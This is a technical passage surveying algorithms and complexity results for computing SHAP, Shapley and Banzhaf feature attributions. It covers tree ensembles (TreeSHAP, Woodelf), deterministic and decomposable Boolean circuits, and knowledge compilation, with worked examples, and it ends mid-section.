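Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced TreeSHAP in 2018, and Lundberg and colleagues extended it in 2019 and 2020. TreeSHAP made it practical to compute Shapley values for trees and is part of the widely used Python package SHAP. Its two versions define absent features differently.

The interventional version computes the average baseline score over a background dataset, such as a sample of the training data. *Explainable AI for Trees* observed that a leaf's contribution depends only on two counts, a and a + b in the notation above. For each pair of an instance and a background row, the algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of leaves. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm without a full proof, which Laberge and Pequignot supplied in 2022. The main step in their proof is showing that removing a feature with no effect on a leaf leaves the other features'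 Shapley values unchanged.

The path-dependent version needs no background data. It uses the "cover" of each node, the number of training examples that reached it. To find the worth of a coalition, it moves down the tree from the root. If a node tests a feature in the coalition, it follows the branch that matches the instance's value. Otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the node's training examples that went down it.

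We can avoid going through all coalitions by grouping them by size. For each test j on the path to a leaf, let m_j be 1 if the instance passes and 0 if it does not, and let r_j be the share of the node's training examples that pass. A coalition's weight at the leaf is the product of m_j for the features it contains and r_j for the others. If each feature occurs once on the path, the total weight of all coalitions of size k is the coefficient of y^k in the product of the factors (r_j + m_j·y). TreeSHAP maintains these totals, already multiplied by the Shapley coefficients. As *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains, an operation called EXTEND updates them as the algorithm moves down a path, and UNWIND removes a feature to compute its score. The algorithm takes about D² steps per leaf.

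When the features are independent in the training data, r_j is the probability of passing test j, and the path-dependent version returns the exact SHAP scores.

### What the path-dependent version computes

Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent worth of a coalition as the expected output of the tree given the known features. Van den Broeck and colleagues used a dataset of six rows to show that this description is wrong in general. In the dataset, (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice each, and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. Suppose the tree tests X1 first and only X2 = 0 is known. Two of the three rows with X2 = 0 have X1 = 0, so the conditional expectation gives the output F(0,0) a weight of 2/3. TreeSHAP gives it 1/2, because at the first node it uses the share of all six rows with X1 = 0 and ignores the known value of X2. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021)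 traces the error to an assumption that the probabilities factor along the path like those of a Markov chain.

The path-dependent scores also depend on the order in which a tree tests the features. The same six rows show this for the classifier X1 AND X2 and the instance (1,1). In every game below, the empty coalition has value 1/3 and the full coalition has value 1.

| Game | Worth of {X1} | Worth of {X2} | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
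|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests X1 first | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests X2 first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Conditional expectation | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average over the six rows as baselines | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two trees compute the same function, and X1 and X2 are interchangeable in both the function and the data. TreeSHAP still ranks the feature that each tree tests first above the other.

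*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the path-dependent game does not approximate the conditional expectation or the baseline average, however large the dataset. It describes two trees with identical outputs and splits of nearly equal quality. TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for each tree on a substantial part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a similar pair from 2,500 observations with only four distinct inputs. Such differences can have legal consequences, because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

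No polynomial-time algorithm can fix this by computing the true conditional expectations from the data unless P = NP, because computing SHAP scores under the empirical distribution is #P-hard. The interventional version is not affected, because its scores depend only on the tree's function and the background data, and it computes them exactly.

### Woodelf

The interventional version processes every pair of instance and background row, so its running time grows with n × m for n instances and m rows. The SHAP package limits the running time by using only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset. PLTreeSHAP, which Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023, reduced n × m to n + m by processing the background data in advance.

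Woodelf, which Nadel and Wettenstein presented in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* in November 2025, does the same using the formula for single terms. For a given instance, each pair of a leaf and a background row produces a term, weighted by the leaf's output divided by m. The sum of these weighted terms is a pseudo-Boolean formula, whose variables are 0 or 1 but whose value can be any real number. The Shapley values of this sum are the instance's scores.

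Writing out this formula for every instance would again take about n × m steps, but most of its terms are repeated. A term depends only on which tests on the path the instance passes and which ones the background row passes. Woodelf records each set of results as a pattern of bits, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A leaf with D tests on its path has only 2^D patterns, regardless of the size of the dataset. The algorithm has four steps:

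1. For each leaf, find the share of background rows that have each pattern.
2. For each pair of an instance pattern and a background pattern, build the term and compute every feature's value in it. Each test has four possible combinations of results, one of which makes the leaf unreachable, so only 3^D of the 4^D pairs need a term.
3. For each instance pattern, average these values over the background patterns, using the shares from step 1.
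4. For each instance, look up the averages for its pattern at every leaf, multiply them by the leaf's output, and add them up over all leaves and trees.

This example uses F with the instance (1,1,1) and all eight inputs as background data. The instance has the pattern 11 at the first leaf and 100 at the second.

| Leaf | Background pattern | Share | Term | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
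| X1 AND X2 | 00 | 1/4 | X1 AND X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 AND X2 | 01 | 1/4 | X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 AND X2 | 10 | 1/4 | X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 AND X2 | 11 | 1/4 | always true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 011 | 1/8 | X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 111 | 1/8 | NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | the other six | 3/4 | unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

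Multiplying the values by the shares gives X1 a total of 5/12, with 3/8 from the first leaf and 1/24 from the second. X2 gets 3/8 − 1/12 = 7/24, and X3 gets −1/12. These are the SHAP scores of F under the uniform distribution.

For T trees, the running time is

O(mTL + nTLD + TL·3^D·D)

The first part is for finding the background patterns, the second for looking up the scores, and the third for building the tables. To compute path-dependent scores instead, Woodelf replaces the shares in step 1 with products of cover ratios.

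Only the formula in step 2 changes for Banzhaf values and for interaction values, which measure how much the presence of one feature changes the score of another. The Shapley interaction value of X2 and X3 is the Shapley value of X3 when X2 is always present minus its value when X2 is always absent. If X2 is present, F reduces to X1, and the Shapley value of X3 is 0. If X2 is absent, F reduces to X1 AND NOT X3, and the Shapley value of X3 is −1/2. The interaction value is therefore 1/2. *Woodelf++* (2026) applies the approach to partial dependence plots, which show how a classifier's average output changes with the value of a feature.

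Nadel and Wettenstein timed Woodelf on ensembles of 100 trees of depth 6. The IEEE-CIS fraud dataset has 397 features, with 472,432 instances to explain and 118,108 background rows. The KDD Cup 1999 network intrusion dataset has 127 features, with about 3 million instances and 4.9 million background rows. Times marked "est." are extrapolations from smaller runs.

| Task | SHAP package | Fastest earlier CPU method | Woodelf, CPU | Woodelf, GPU |
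|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, path-dependent | 151 s | 16 s | 6 s | 3.3 s |
| IEEE-CIS, background data | 10 days (est.) | 245 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| KDD Cup, path-dependent | 51 min | 373 s | 96 s | 3.3 s |
| KDD Cup, background data | 8 years (est.) | 44 min | 162 s | 16 s |
| KDD Cup, background data, interactions | not available | 105 min (est.) | 262 s | 19 s |

An earlier GPU program was faster than Woodelf on one task, the path-dependent scores for IEEE-CIS, which it computed in 0.9 seconds.

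### Deep trees

The factor 3^D is 729 for trees of depth 6 but more than 14 million for depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the work of averaging a table from 3^D to about 2^D·D steps. A term without the variable x is the sum of two terms, one with x added and one with NOT x added, and by linearity the same holds for the values. The table entries for a test that both inputs pass are therefore sums of the entries for the cases where only one passes, and the entries for the case where neither passes are zero. This leaves two cases per test to compute instead of three.

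In experiments on IEEE-CIS, with the larger part of the data as background, the original Woodelf took 58 minutes for trees of depth 12, and the new version of Woodelf took 104 seconds. At depth 15, the original took about 36 hours and the new version 285 seconds. At depth 21, the new version took 3 hours, while the original and PLTreeSHAP ran out of memory on a machine with 50 gigabytes. At depth 6, the new version was slightly slower than the original, at 14 seconds instead of 12.

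The running time still grows exponentially with depth. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids this, but its running time includes the factor n × m. Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can avoid both. The difficulty comes from dependence between features in the background data. If the features were independent, the share of each pattern would be a product of separate probabilities, and the polynomial method of path-dependent TreeSHAP would give the scores in about D² steps per leaf.

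For many ensembles, depth is not a serious problem. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* considers CatBoost, a library whose trees test the same feature at every node of a level and are rarely deeper than 15. The paper's algorithm computes the scores for every leaf in advance. Explaining an instance then only requires finding its leaf in each tree and adding up the stored scores.

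### Sums and votes

Boosted ensembles add the outputs of their trees, and some random forests average them. Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear, so the scores of such an ensemble are the sums or averages of its trees' scores. Computing them for 100 trees therefore takes only 100 times as long as for one.

Linearity does not help if the ensemble outputs the majority class of its trees, because that class is not a sum of the trees' outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva turned CNF formulas into voting forests that compute the same functions. Shapley and Banzhaf values, like SHAP scores, are therefore #P-hard to compute for voting forests, even if no tree tests more than two features.

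Leaves of different trees can overlap, so to divide the inputs into regions where the vote is constant, we choose one leaf from each tree and combine their conditions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes an exact algorithm that goes through all these combinations. Each consistent combination is a term. Since leaves of the same tree never overlap, no two of these terms are true together, and we can apply the closed form to those where the majority votes 1. In the forest for F described earlier, the three trees have two, three and one leaves, which gives six combinations. The forest votes 1 on X1 AND X2 and on X1 AND NOT X2 AND NOT X3, which are the two leaves of the single tree for F.

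An ensemble of k trees with at most L leaves each has up to L^k combinations of one leaf per tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have up to 262,144, which is manageable, but 100 such trees have up to about 4 × 10^180.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the comparison to other distributions and again finds that SHAP is easier to compute for "soft voting", where the trees' numerical outputs are averaged, than for "hard voting", where each tree votes for a class. This holds only for scores that explain the average itself. Computing scores that explain whether the average exceeds 1/2 is again #P-hard, just as explaining a linear classifier's decision is harder than explaining its points total.

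The two kinds of scores can differ noticeably. In the forest for F, under the uniform distribution and for the instance (1,1,1), the SHAP scores of X1, X2 and X3 are 1/6, 1/8 and −1/24 for the share of votes, and 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12 for the decision. In absolute value, X1's score is four times X3's for the share of votes and five times X3's for the decision.

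## Deterministic and decomposable circuits

Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a decision tree, so the scores of the leaves add up to the scores of the tree. Deterministic and decomposable circuits generalize decision trees and can be exponentially smaller than a tree for the same function. Their exact scores can still be computed in polynomial time.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates. Its lowest gates are variables and constants, the gates above them compute NOT, AND or OR, and one gate gives the output. Several gates can use the same gate's result, so a part that a formula would have to repeat needs to appear only once in a circuit. The size |C| of a circuit C is the number of wires connecting its gates.

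### The two properties

An AND gate is decomposable if its inputs share no variables. If the features are independent, the probability that the AND is true is then the product of its inputs' probabilities. The AND in (A OR B) AND (B OR C) is not decomposable because both clauses contain B. Under the uniform distribution, each clause is true with probability 3/4, so the product is 9/16, but the formula is true with probability 5/8.

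An OR gate is deterministic if no two of its inputs are ever true together. The probability that the OR is true is then the sum of its inputs' probabilities. X2 OR NOT X3 is not deterministic because both parts are true when X2 = 1 and X3 = 0, and adding their probabilities gives 1 instead of 3/4. X2 OR (NOT X2 AND NOT X3) is the same function and is deterministic. This gives a circuit with both properties for the example function:

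F = X1 AND (X2 OR (NOT X2 AND NOT X3))

Another way to fix an OR gate that violates determinism is to replace it with AND and NOT gates. Karmakar and colleagues do this in their example (A AND B) OR (C AND D), whose two parts can both be true. The equivalent circuit NOT (NOT (A AND B) AND NOT (C AND D)) has no OR gates, so it is deterministic, and it is decomposable because the two parts share no variables. The same rewriting turns the decomposition trees used for database queries into deterministic and decomposable circuits.

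Checking decomposability only requires comparing sets of variables. Checking determinism can require deciding whether two parts of a circuit can be true together, which is NP-complete in general. Most circuits in use are therefore deterministic by construction, for example because every OR separates the cases x = 1 and x = 0 of some variable x.

### Trees and diagrams as circuits

If a node of a decision tree tests x, and T1 and T0 are circuits for its two subtrees, the node becomes

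(x AND T1) OR (NOT x AND T0)

The OR is deterministic because x cannot have both values. The ANDs are decomposable as long as no path tests x again.

The translation also works for binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. A diagram is free (an FBDD) if no path tests a variable twice, and ordered (an OBDD) if all paths also test the variables in the same order. Arenas and colleagues show that the translation takes linear time for trees and free diagrams.

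Merging can save a lot of space. One example is the function that is 1 if an odd number of its n features are 1. Changing any feature always changes the output, so every path of a decision tree has to test all n features, and the tree has 2^n leaves. An ordered diagram needs at most two nodes per feature, one for an even and one for an odd number of ones so far. For 30 features, that is 59 nodes instead of about a billion leaves. The table of partial sums for a threshold rule is also an ordered diagram, with a node for each pair of a feature and a possible sum so far.

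The size of an ordered diagram can depend heavily on the variable order. Take the OR of the 20 pairs A1 AND B1, A2 AND B2, ..., A20 AND B20, where all 40 variables are different. A diagram that tests the variables pair by pair needs 40 nodes. One that tests all the A's before the B's needs over a million nodes, because it has to distinguish every combination of A's. A circuit with NOT gates, built like the one for (A AND B) OR (C AND D), doesn't require a choice of order, and its size is proportional to the number of pairs.

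Circuits in which NOT applies only to variables are known as d-DNNFs, for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, define several subclasses. In a decision-DNNF, every OR splits on a variable, as in the translation of trees. In a sentential decision diagram, it splits on a list of mutually exclusive conditions. Their example of a d-DNNF is

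((x1 AND x4) OR (NOT x1 AND x4)) AND (x3 OR (NOT x3 AND x2))

This simplifies to x4 AND (x3 OR x2), which is the lender's points rule with x4 as the steady job. The variable x1 appears in the circuit but has no effect on the output, so all its scores are 0.

Arenas and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a deterministic and decomposable circuit can also be exponentially smaller than any free diagram for the same function. A polynomial-time algorithm for these circuits is therefore a much stronger result than one for trees.

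### One list per gate

The reduction of SHAP scores to expected values already implies that such an algorithm exists, but using the reduction requires repeated oracle calls and solving equations. Arenas and colleagues give a direct algorithm that processes the circuit from the bottom up.

It first rewrites the circuit so that every AND and OR gate has two inputs. Then, for each gate with m variables below it, it computes the same sums v_0, …, v_m as in that reduction. Here v_k is the sum, over all sets S of k of these variables, of the probability that the gate outputs 1 when the variables in S have their values from the instance.

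In the rules below, p(y) is the probability that y = 1, e(y) is the value of y in the instance, and u and w are the lists of a gate's inputs.

- A constant gate has a single entry, v_0, equal to the constant.
- A variable gate y has v_0 = p(y) and v_1 = e(y).
- A NOT gate has v_k = (m choose k) − u_k, because there are (m choose k) sets of size k and each probability q becomes 1 − q.
- An OR gate whose inputs have the same variables has v_k = u_k + w_k.
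- An AND gate has v_k = Σ u_i × w_j, where the sum runs over all i and j with i + j = k. This operation, called convolution, also gives the coefficients of a product of two polynomials.

The OR rule relies on determinism. The inputs are never true together, so for every set S the probability of the OR is the sum of their probabilities. The AND rule relies on decomposability. Because the two inputs share no variables, each set S splits in exactly one way into variables of the first input and variables of the second, and the inputs are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The NOT rule needs neither property.

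The inputs of an OR gate can have different variables, as in X2 OR (NOT X2 AND NOT X3). The usual remedy, called smoothing, replaces X2 with X2 AND (X3 OR NOT X3), but doing this throughout can make the circuit n times larger. The added part is always true, so for r missing variables its list is simply (r choose 0), …, (r choose r). The algorithm can therefore leave the circuit as it is and correct the OR rule:

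v_k = Σ_i u_i × (r choose k−i) + Σ_j w_j × (s choose k−j)

Here r is the number of variables that occur only below the second input, and s the number that occur only below the first.

To score a feature x, the algorithm computes the lists twice, once with x replaced by the constant 1 and once by 0. Both replacements keep the circuit deterministic and decomposable. Let γ_k and δ_k be the resulting entries at the output gate. As long as x is unknown, the expectations for coalitions of size k add up to p(x)γ_k + (1 − p(x))δ_k. Once x is known, they add up to γ_k if e(x) = 1 and to δ_k if e(x) = 0. In both cases the change is (e(x) − p(x)) × (γ_k − δ_k), so

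SHAP(x) = (e(x) − p(x)) × Σ_k k!(n−k−1)!/n! × (γ_k − δ_k)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. Features that do not occur in the circuit have a score of 0 and do not count towards n.

Combining two lists takes at most about n² multiplications, so the running time is O(|C|n²) per feature if every arithmetic operation counts as one step. But the numbers can be long. For a related algorithm, Karmakar and colleagues estimate that probabilities with b bits produce intermediate results with about b × n bits.

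The same program computes Shapley values in the plain game if we set every p(y) to 0 and every e(y) to 1. The lists then contain the counts by size. For F[X1:=1], the list of NOT X2 AND NOT X3 is 1, 0, 0. The list of X2 is 0, 1, which becomes 0, 1, 1 after the correction for X3. The two lists add up to 1, 1, 1, the counts found earlier.

### A classifier for conference papers

Arenas and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a classifier that accepts or rejects papers submitted to a conference. Its features are whether the paper follows the guidelines (G), has a deep theoretical result (D), introduces a new framework (N) and has nice applications (A). The classifier is

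G AND (D OR (NOT D AND N AND A))

The instance is a paper with G = N = A = 1 and D = 0, and the classifier accepts it. The distribution is uniform. To score N, we compute the lists with N = 1 and N = 0.

| Part of the circuit | List for N = 1 | List for N = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| D | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| NOT D | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| A | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| NOT D AND N AND A | 1/4, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
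| D, corrected for A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| D OR (NOT D AND N AND A) | 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Output | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 |

The differences in the last row are 1/8, 3/4, 3/2 and 1. With four features, the Shapley coefficients are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the weighted sum is 15/32. Multiplying by e(N) − p(N) = 1/2 gives a score of 15/64. The same method gives the scores of the other features.

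| Feature | Value | Differences γ_k − δ_k | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows guidelines | 1 | 5/8, 7/4, 2, 1 | 23/64 |
| Deep theoretical result | 0 | 3/8, 5/4, 1, 0 | −9/64 |
| New framework | 1 | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 15/64 |
| Nice applications | 1 | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 15/64 |

The scores add up to 44/64 = 11/16. The classifier accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers, so M(e) − E[M] is 1 − 5/16 = 11/16, as efficiency requires. Following the guidelines has the highest score because the classifier accepts only papers that follow them. The missing theoretical result has a negative score because having one would have made acceptance more likely.

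A simpler method gives the lists for the uniform distribution. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, count the satisfying assignments by the number of features on which they agree with the instance. The five accepted papers agree with the instance on 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 features. An assignment that agrees on ℓ features is consistent with (ℓ choose k) coalitions of size k. For k = 2, this gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 11. Each coalition leaves two features open, so dividing by 2² gives v_2 = 11/4 for the whole circuit. For other product distributions, counting is not enough because the assignments have different probabilities.

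### Why neither property can go

Arenas and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for circuits that are only deterministic or only decomposable, even under the uniform distribution. The proof uses De Morgan's laws. Replacing every A AND B with NOT (NOT A OR NOT B) leaves no AND gates, so the circuit is trivially decomposable. Replacing every A OR B with NOT (NOT A AND NOT B) leaves no OR gates, so the circuit is trivially deterministic. Either replacement works on any circuit in linear time. An algorithm that required only one of the properties could therefore compute SHAP scores for any circuit, and the sum of the scores would give the circuit's number of satisfying assignments.

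The same is true even when NOT gates apply only to variables, as in DNF and CNF formulas. Each term of a DNF is a decomposable AND, but the OR of the terms may not be deterministic, because two terms can be true at once. We can make each clause of a CNF deterministic, for instance by writing A OR B as A OR (NOT A AND B), but the AND of the clauses may not be decomposable, because clauses can share variables.

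### All features in one pass

Scoring n features one at a time repeats most of the work n times. We can avoid this by treating the probability that the circuit is true as a function P of the features' probabilities p_1, …, p_n. Because of the two properties, we can compute P by evaluating the circuit with ordinary arithmetic: an AND multiplies its inputs, an OR adds them, and a NOT subtracts its input from 1. For the example function,

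P = p1 × (p2 + (1 − p2)(1 − p3)) = p1 − p1p3 + p1p2p3

This polynomial gave the Shapley values of F in the first worked example. Guillermo Owen introduced such polynomials into game theory in 1972 as multilinear extensions. "Multilinear" means that no variable has an exponent above 1. P is therefore linear in each p_i, and its partial derivative with respect to p_i is its value at p_i = 1 minus its value at p_i = 0. This derivative is the expected marginal contribution of feature i when every other feature j joins independently with probability p_j.

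This expected contribution is the normalized Banzhaf value if every probability is 1/2, and the Shapley value if all features share a probability t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The normalized Banzhaf values are therefore the partial derivatives at p_1 = … = p_n = 1/2, as Abramovich and colleagues prove for decomposition trees. The Shapley values are the partial derivatives at p_1 = … = p_n = t, integrated over t from 0 to 1.

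| Variable | Partial derivative of P | At 1/2 (Banzhaf) | At t | Integral (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 − p3 + p2p3 | 3/4 | 1 − t + t² | 5/6 |
| X2 | p1p3 | 1/4 | t² | 1/3 |
| X3 | −p1 + p1p2 | −1/4 | −t + t² | −1/6 |

Writing out P as a sum of products could take exponential time, but back-propagation, the method used to train neural networks, computes all its partial derivatives at a given point without doing so. A first pass goes up the circuit and computes the value of every gate. A second pass goes down from the output and computes how fast the output changes with the value of each gate. The output gate starts with a derivative of 1, and the other gates follow from the chain rule:

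- An input of an AND gate gets the gate's derivative times the value of the other input.
- An input of an OR gate gets the gate's derivative.
- The input of a NOT gate gets the gate's derivative times −1.
- If a gate feeds several others, its derivative is the sum of what it gets from each.

For F with all probabilities equal to 1/2, the two passes give the following numbers.

| Gate | Value | Derivative |
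|---|---|---|
| Output | 3/8 | 1 |
| X2 OR (NOT X2 AND NOT X3) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| NOT X2 AND NOT X3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| NOT X2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| NOT X3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| X3 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The last three derivatives are the normalized Banzhaf values. X2 feeds both the OR gate and a NOT gate, so its value is the sum of two contributions.

Both passes take a fixed number of steps per wire, so computing all n Banzhaf values takes O(|C|) steps, about as many as evaluating the circuit a few times. Abramovich and colleagues trace the idea to Baur and Strassen's theorem that computing all partial derivatives of a function given by an arithmetic circuit takes only a constant factor longer than computing the function. They also mention Adnan Darwiche's use of derivatives for inference in Bayesian networks.

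### Shapley values and SHAP scores from gradients

For Shapley values, Abramovich and colleagues keep a list for each node, with one entry per coalition size. The upward pass computes the lists, and the downward pass starts with the Shapley coefficients at the root and finds the derivative for every entry. These lists account for the extra factor of n² in the running time.

We can also compute the integral directly. Each partial derivative is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and a weighted sum of its values at n fixed points gives its integral exactly. For degrees up to 3, Simpson's rule needs only the three points t = 0, 1/2 and 1, with weights 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The derivative for X1 is 1, 3/4 and 1 at these points, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 5/6.

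SHAP scores can be computed the same way, using a different path. Suppose each feature's value is known with probability t. Feature j then equals 1 with probability q_j = (1 − t) × p(j) + t × e(j), which changes linearly from p(j) to e(j) as t goes from 0 to 1. Learning the value of feature i changes the probability that it equals 1 from p(i) to e(i), so its expected marginal contribution is e(i) − p(i) times the partial derivative of P with respect to feature i's probability, evaluated at q. The SHAP score is the integral of this product over t from 0 to 1.

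For the conference paper, the derivatives have degree 3, so three upward and three downward passes give all four scores. The average in the table uses the weights of Simpson's rule.

| Feature | t = 0 | t = 1/2 | t = 1 | Weighted average | e − p | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows guidelines | 5/8 | 43/64 | 1 | 23/32 | 1/2 | 23/64 |
| Deep theoretical result | 3/8 | 21/64 | 0 | 9/32 | −1/2 | −9/64 |
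| New framework | 1/8 | 27/64 | 1 | 15/32 | 1/2 | 15/64 |
| Nice applications | 1/8 | 27/64 | 1 | 15/32 | 1/2 | 15/64 |

With n points, this method takes O(|C|n) steps for all features together, compared with O(|C|n³) for running the list algorithm once per feature. This speedup assumes that each arithmetic operation counts as one step. With many equally spaced points, some of the weights are large and have opposite signs, so rounding errors grow and the computation needs exact fractions. Gaussian quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, avoids this problem by using positive weights. It needs only about n/2 points, but they are irrational, so the results are accurate only up to rounding.

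### Why the Banzhaf value is cheaper

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so the algorithm can combine all coalition sizes into one number per gate. For the Shapley value, it has to keep the sizes separate in a list or repeat the computation at many values of t. For a circuit with 10,000 wires and 100 features, back-propagation takes about 10^4 steps for all Banzhaf values and 10^6 for all Shapley values, ignoring constant factors. The list algorithm, run once per feature, takes about 10^10 steps for all Shapley values.

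Karmakar and colleagues find a similar gap for a single variable, with bounds of O(|C|n) for the Banzhaf value and O(|C|n³) for the Shapley value. Both bounds include a factor of n for smoothing. Adding a variable that has no effect on a gate doubles the gate's number of satisfying assignments but leaves its probability unchanged, so back-propagation needs no smoothing.

The gap between Shapley and Banzhaf computation times widens when each player takes part only with some probability. To compute expected Shapley values, Karmakar and colleagues have to track both the number of participants and the number of coalition members. Each gate then has a table with about n² entries instead of a list, and combining two tables takes about n⁴ steps. With smoothing, the total is O(|C|n⁵) for one variable. If all players take part with the same probability, this falls to about |C|n³ + n⁴. The expected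 Banzhaf value still takes only O(|C|n) steps.

### Features with more than two values

Arenas and colleagues extend the list algorithm to features with any finite number of values. The variable gates contain conditions of the form x = v. For such a gate, v_0 is the probability that x has the value v, and v_1 is 1 if x has this value in the instance and 0 otherwise. The rules for the other gates do not change. To score x, the algorithm computes the output list once for each possible value of x. It then subtracts the average of these lists, weighted by the values' probabilities, from the list for the instance's value.

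Suppose a lender accepts applicants who have a steady job and either own or rent their home. Half of all applicants have a steady job, while a quarter own their home, half rent, and a quarter do neither. The OR of "home = own" and "home = rent" is deterministic because the home feature has only one value for each applicant. For an applicant with a job and a rented home, the two conditions have the lists 1/4, 0 and 1/2, 1, which add up to 3/4, 1 for the OR. The probability of acceptance is 3/8 if nothing is known, 3/4 if only the job is known, 1/2 if only the home is known, and 1 if both are known. The SHAP scores are 7/16 for the job and 3/16 for the home.

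A numeric feature such as age fits this scheme if the circuit compares it with only a few thresholds, because each interval between thresholds can serve as one value. Arenas and colleagues leave the general case of continuous features open.

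## Compiling formulas and neural networks into circuits

Few classifiers come as deterministic and decomposable circuits. A lender's rules may be a CNF, and many other classifiers are neural networks. Knowledge compilation rewrites such a classifier as an equivalent circuit with both properties. The scores depend only on the function a classifier computes, so the circuit has the same scores as the original. Compilation can take exponential time, but it only has to run once, because the same circuit works for every instance, feature and product distribution. Arenas and colleagues suggested this approach for neural networks whose neurons output only two values.

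### From clauses to a circuit

Modern compilers build on DPLL, a search procedure for satisfying assignments from the early 1960s, as *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) explains. A search can stop at the first satisfying assignment. A compiler goes through all cases and records its steps as a circuit, using three operations:

- **Branching.** It picks a variable x, compiles F[x:=1] and F[x:=0], and joins the results as (x AND F[x:=1]) OR (NOT x AND F[x:=0]). This OR is deterministic.
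- **Splitting.** If the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variable in common, it compiles each group separately and joins them with a decomposable AND.
- **Reuse.** It stores every part it has compiled. When the same clauses turn up again, it adds a wire to the stored part.

The formula (A OR B) AND (B OR C) AND (C OR D) AND (D OR E) needs all three. Suppose the compiler branches on B first.

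1. If B is 0, the first two clauses force A and C to be 1, which also makes the third clause true. The remaining parts A, C and D OR E share no variables, so the compiler splits them.
2. To compile D OR E, it branches on D and gets K = D OR (NOT D AND E), which it stores.
3. If B is 1, the clauses C OR D and D OR E remain, and the compiler branches on C. If C is 1, only D OR E is left, so it reuses K. If C is 0, D must be 1, which makes the last clause true as well.

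The result is

(B AND ((C AND K) OR (NOT C AND D))) OR (NOT B AND A AND C AND K)

If each variable is 1 with probability 1/2, K is true with probability 3/4 and the whole circuit is true with probability 5/16 + 3/32 = 13/32, so the formula has 13 satisfying assignments. A affects the output only through the last AND, so its normalized Banzhaf value is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16.

Reusing compiled formulas matters more as the chain gets longer. If a compiler works through a chain of 40 variables from one end, it produces only about 40 different remaining formulas. If it didn't store the results, it would compile these formulas more than 100 million times in total.

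### Target forms and compilers

Compilers can produce several of the forms described earlier, including ordered diagrams, decision-DNNFs and d-DNNFs. The procedure above produces decision-DNNFs, which are less restricted than ordered diagrams because they can split into independent parts and use a different variable order on each path.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) follows a vtree, a binary tree with the variables at its leaves. The vtree determines which group of variables the conditions at each OR test. For (A AND B) OR (C AND D), a vtree might put A and B on the left and C and D on the right. At the top OR of the SDD, the output is then 1 if A AND B is true, and C AND D otherwise. When every left-hand group has a single variable, the SDD is an ordered diagram.

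The leading d-DNNF compilers are C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD, which typically produce decision-DNNFs, according to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026). PySDD is a Python package for SDDs, which have the advantage of being easy to combine. Shi, Shih and colleagues note in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) that joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes O(s × t) steps, and negating one takes linear time. A program can therefore compile a classifier gate by gate, although the diagrams may grow at every step.

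Compiling into a stricter form takes longer. In experiments with formulas that also contain arithmetic conditions, *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) reports that substantially more instances compiled into d-DNNFs than into ordered diagrams or SDDs, and in much less time. One reason is that ordered diagrams and SDDs are canonical, so each function has only one reduced diagram for a fixed variable order or vtree, while a d-DNNF compiler can choose among different circuits for the same function.

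### How large the circuit gets

The best-known size guarantee uses the primal graph of a CNF. This graph has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same clause, and its treewidth measures how close it is to a tree.

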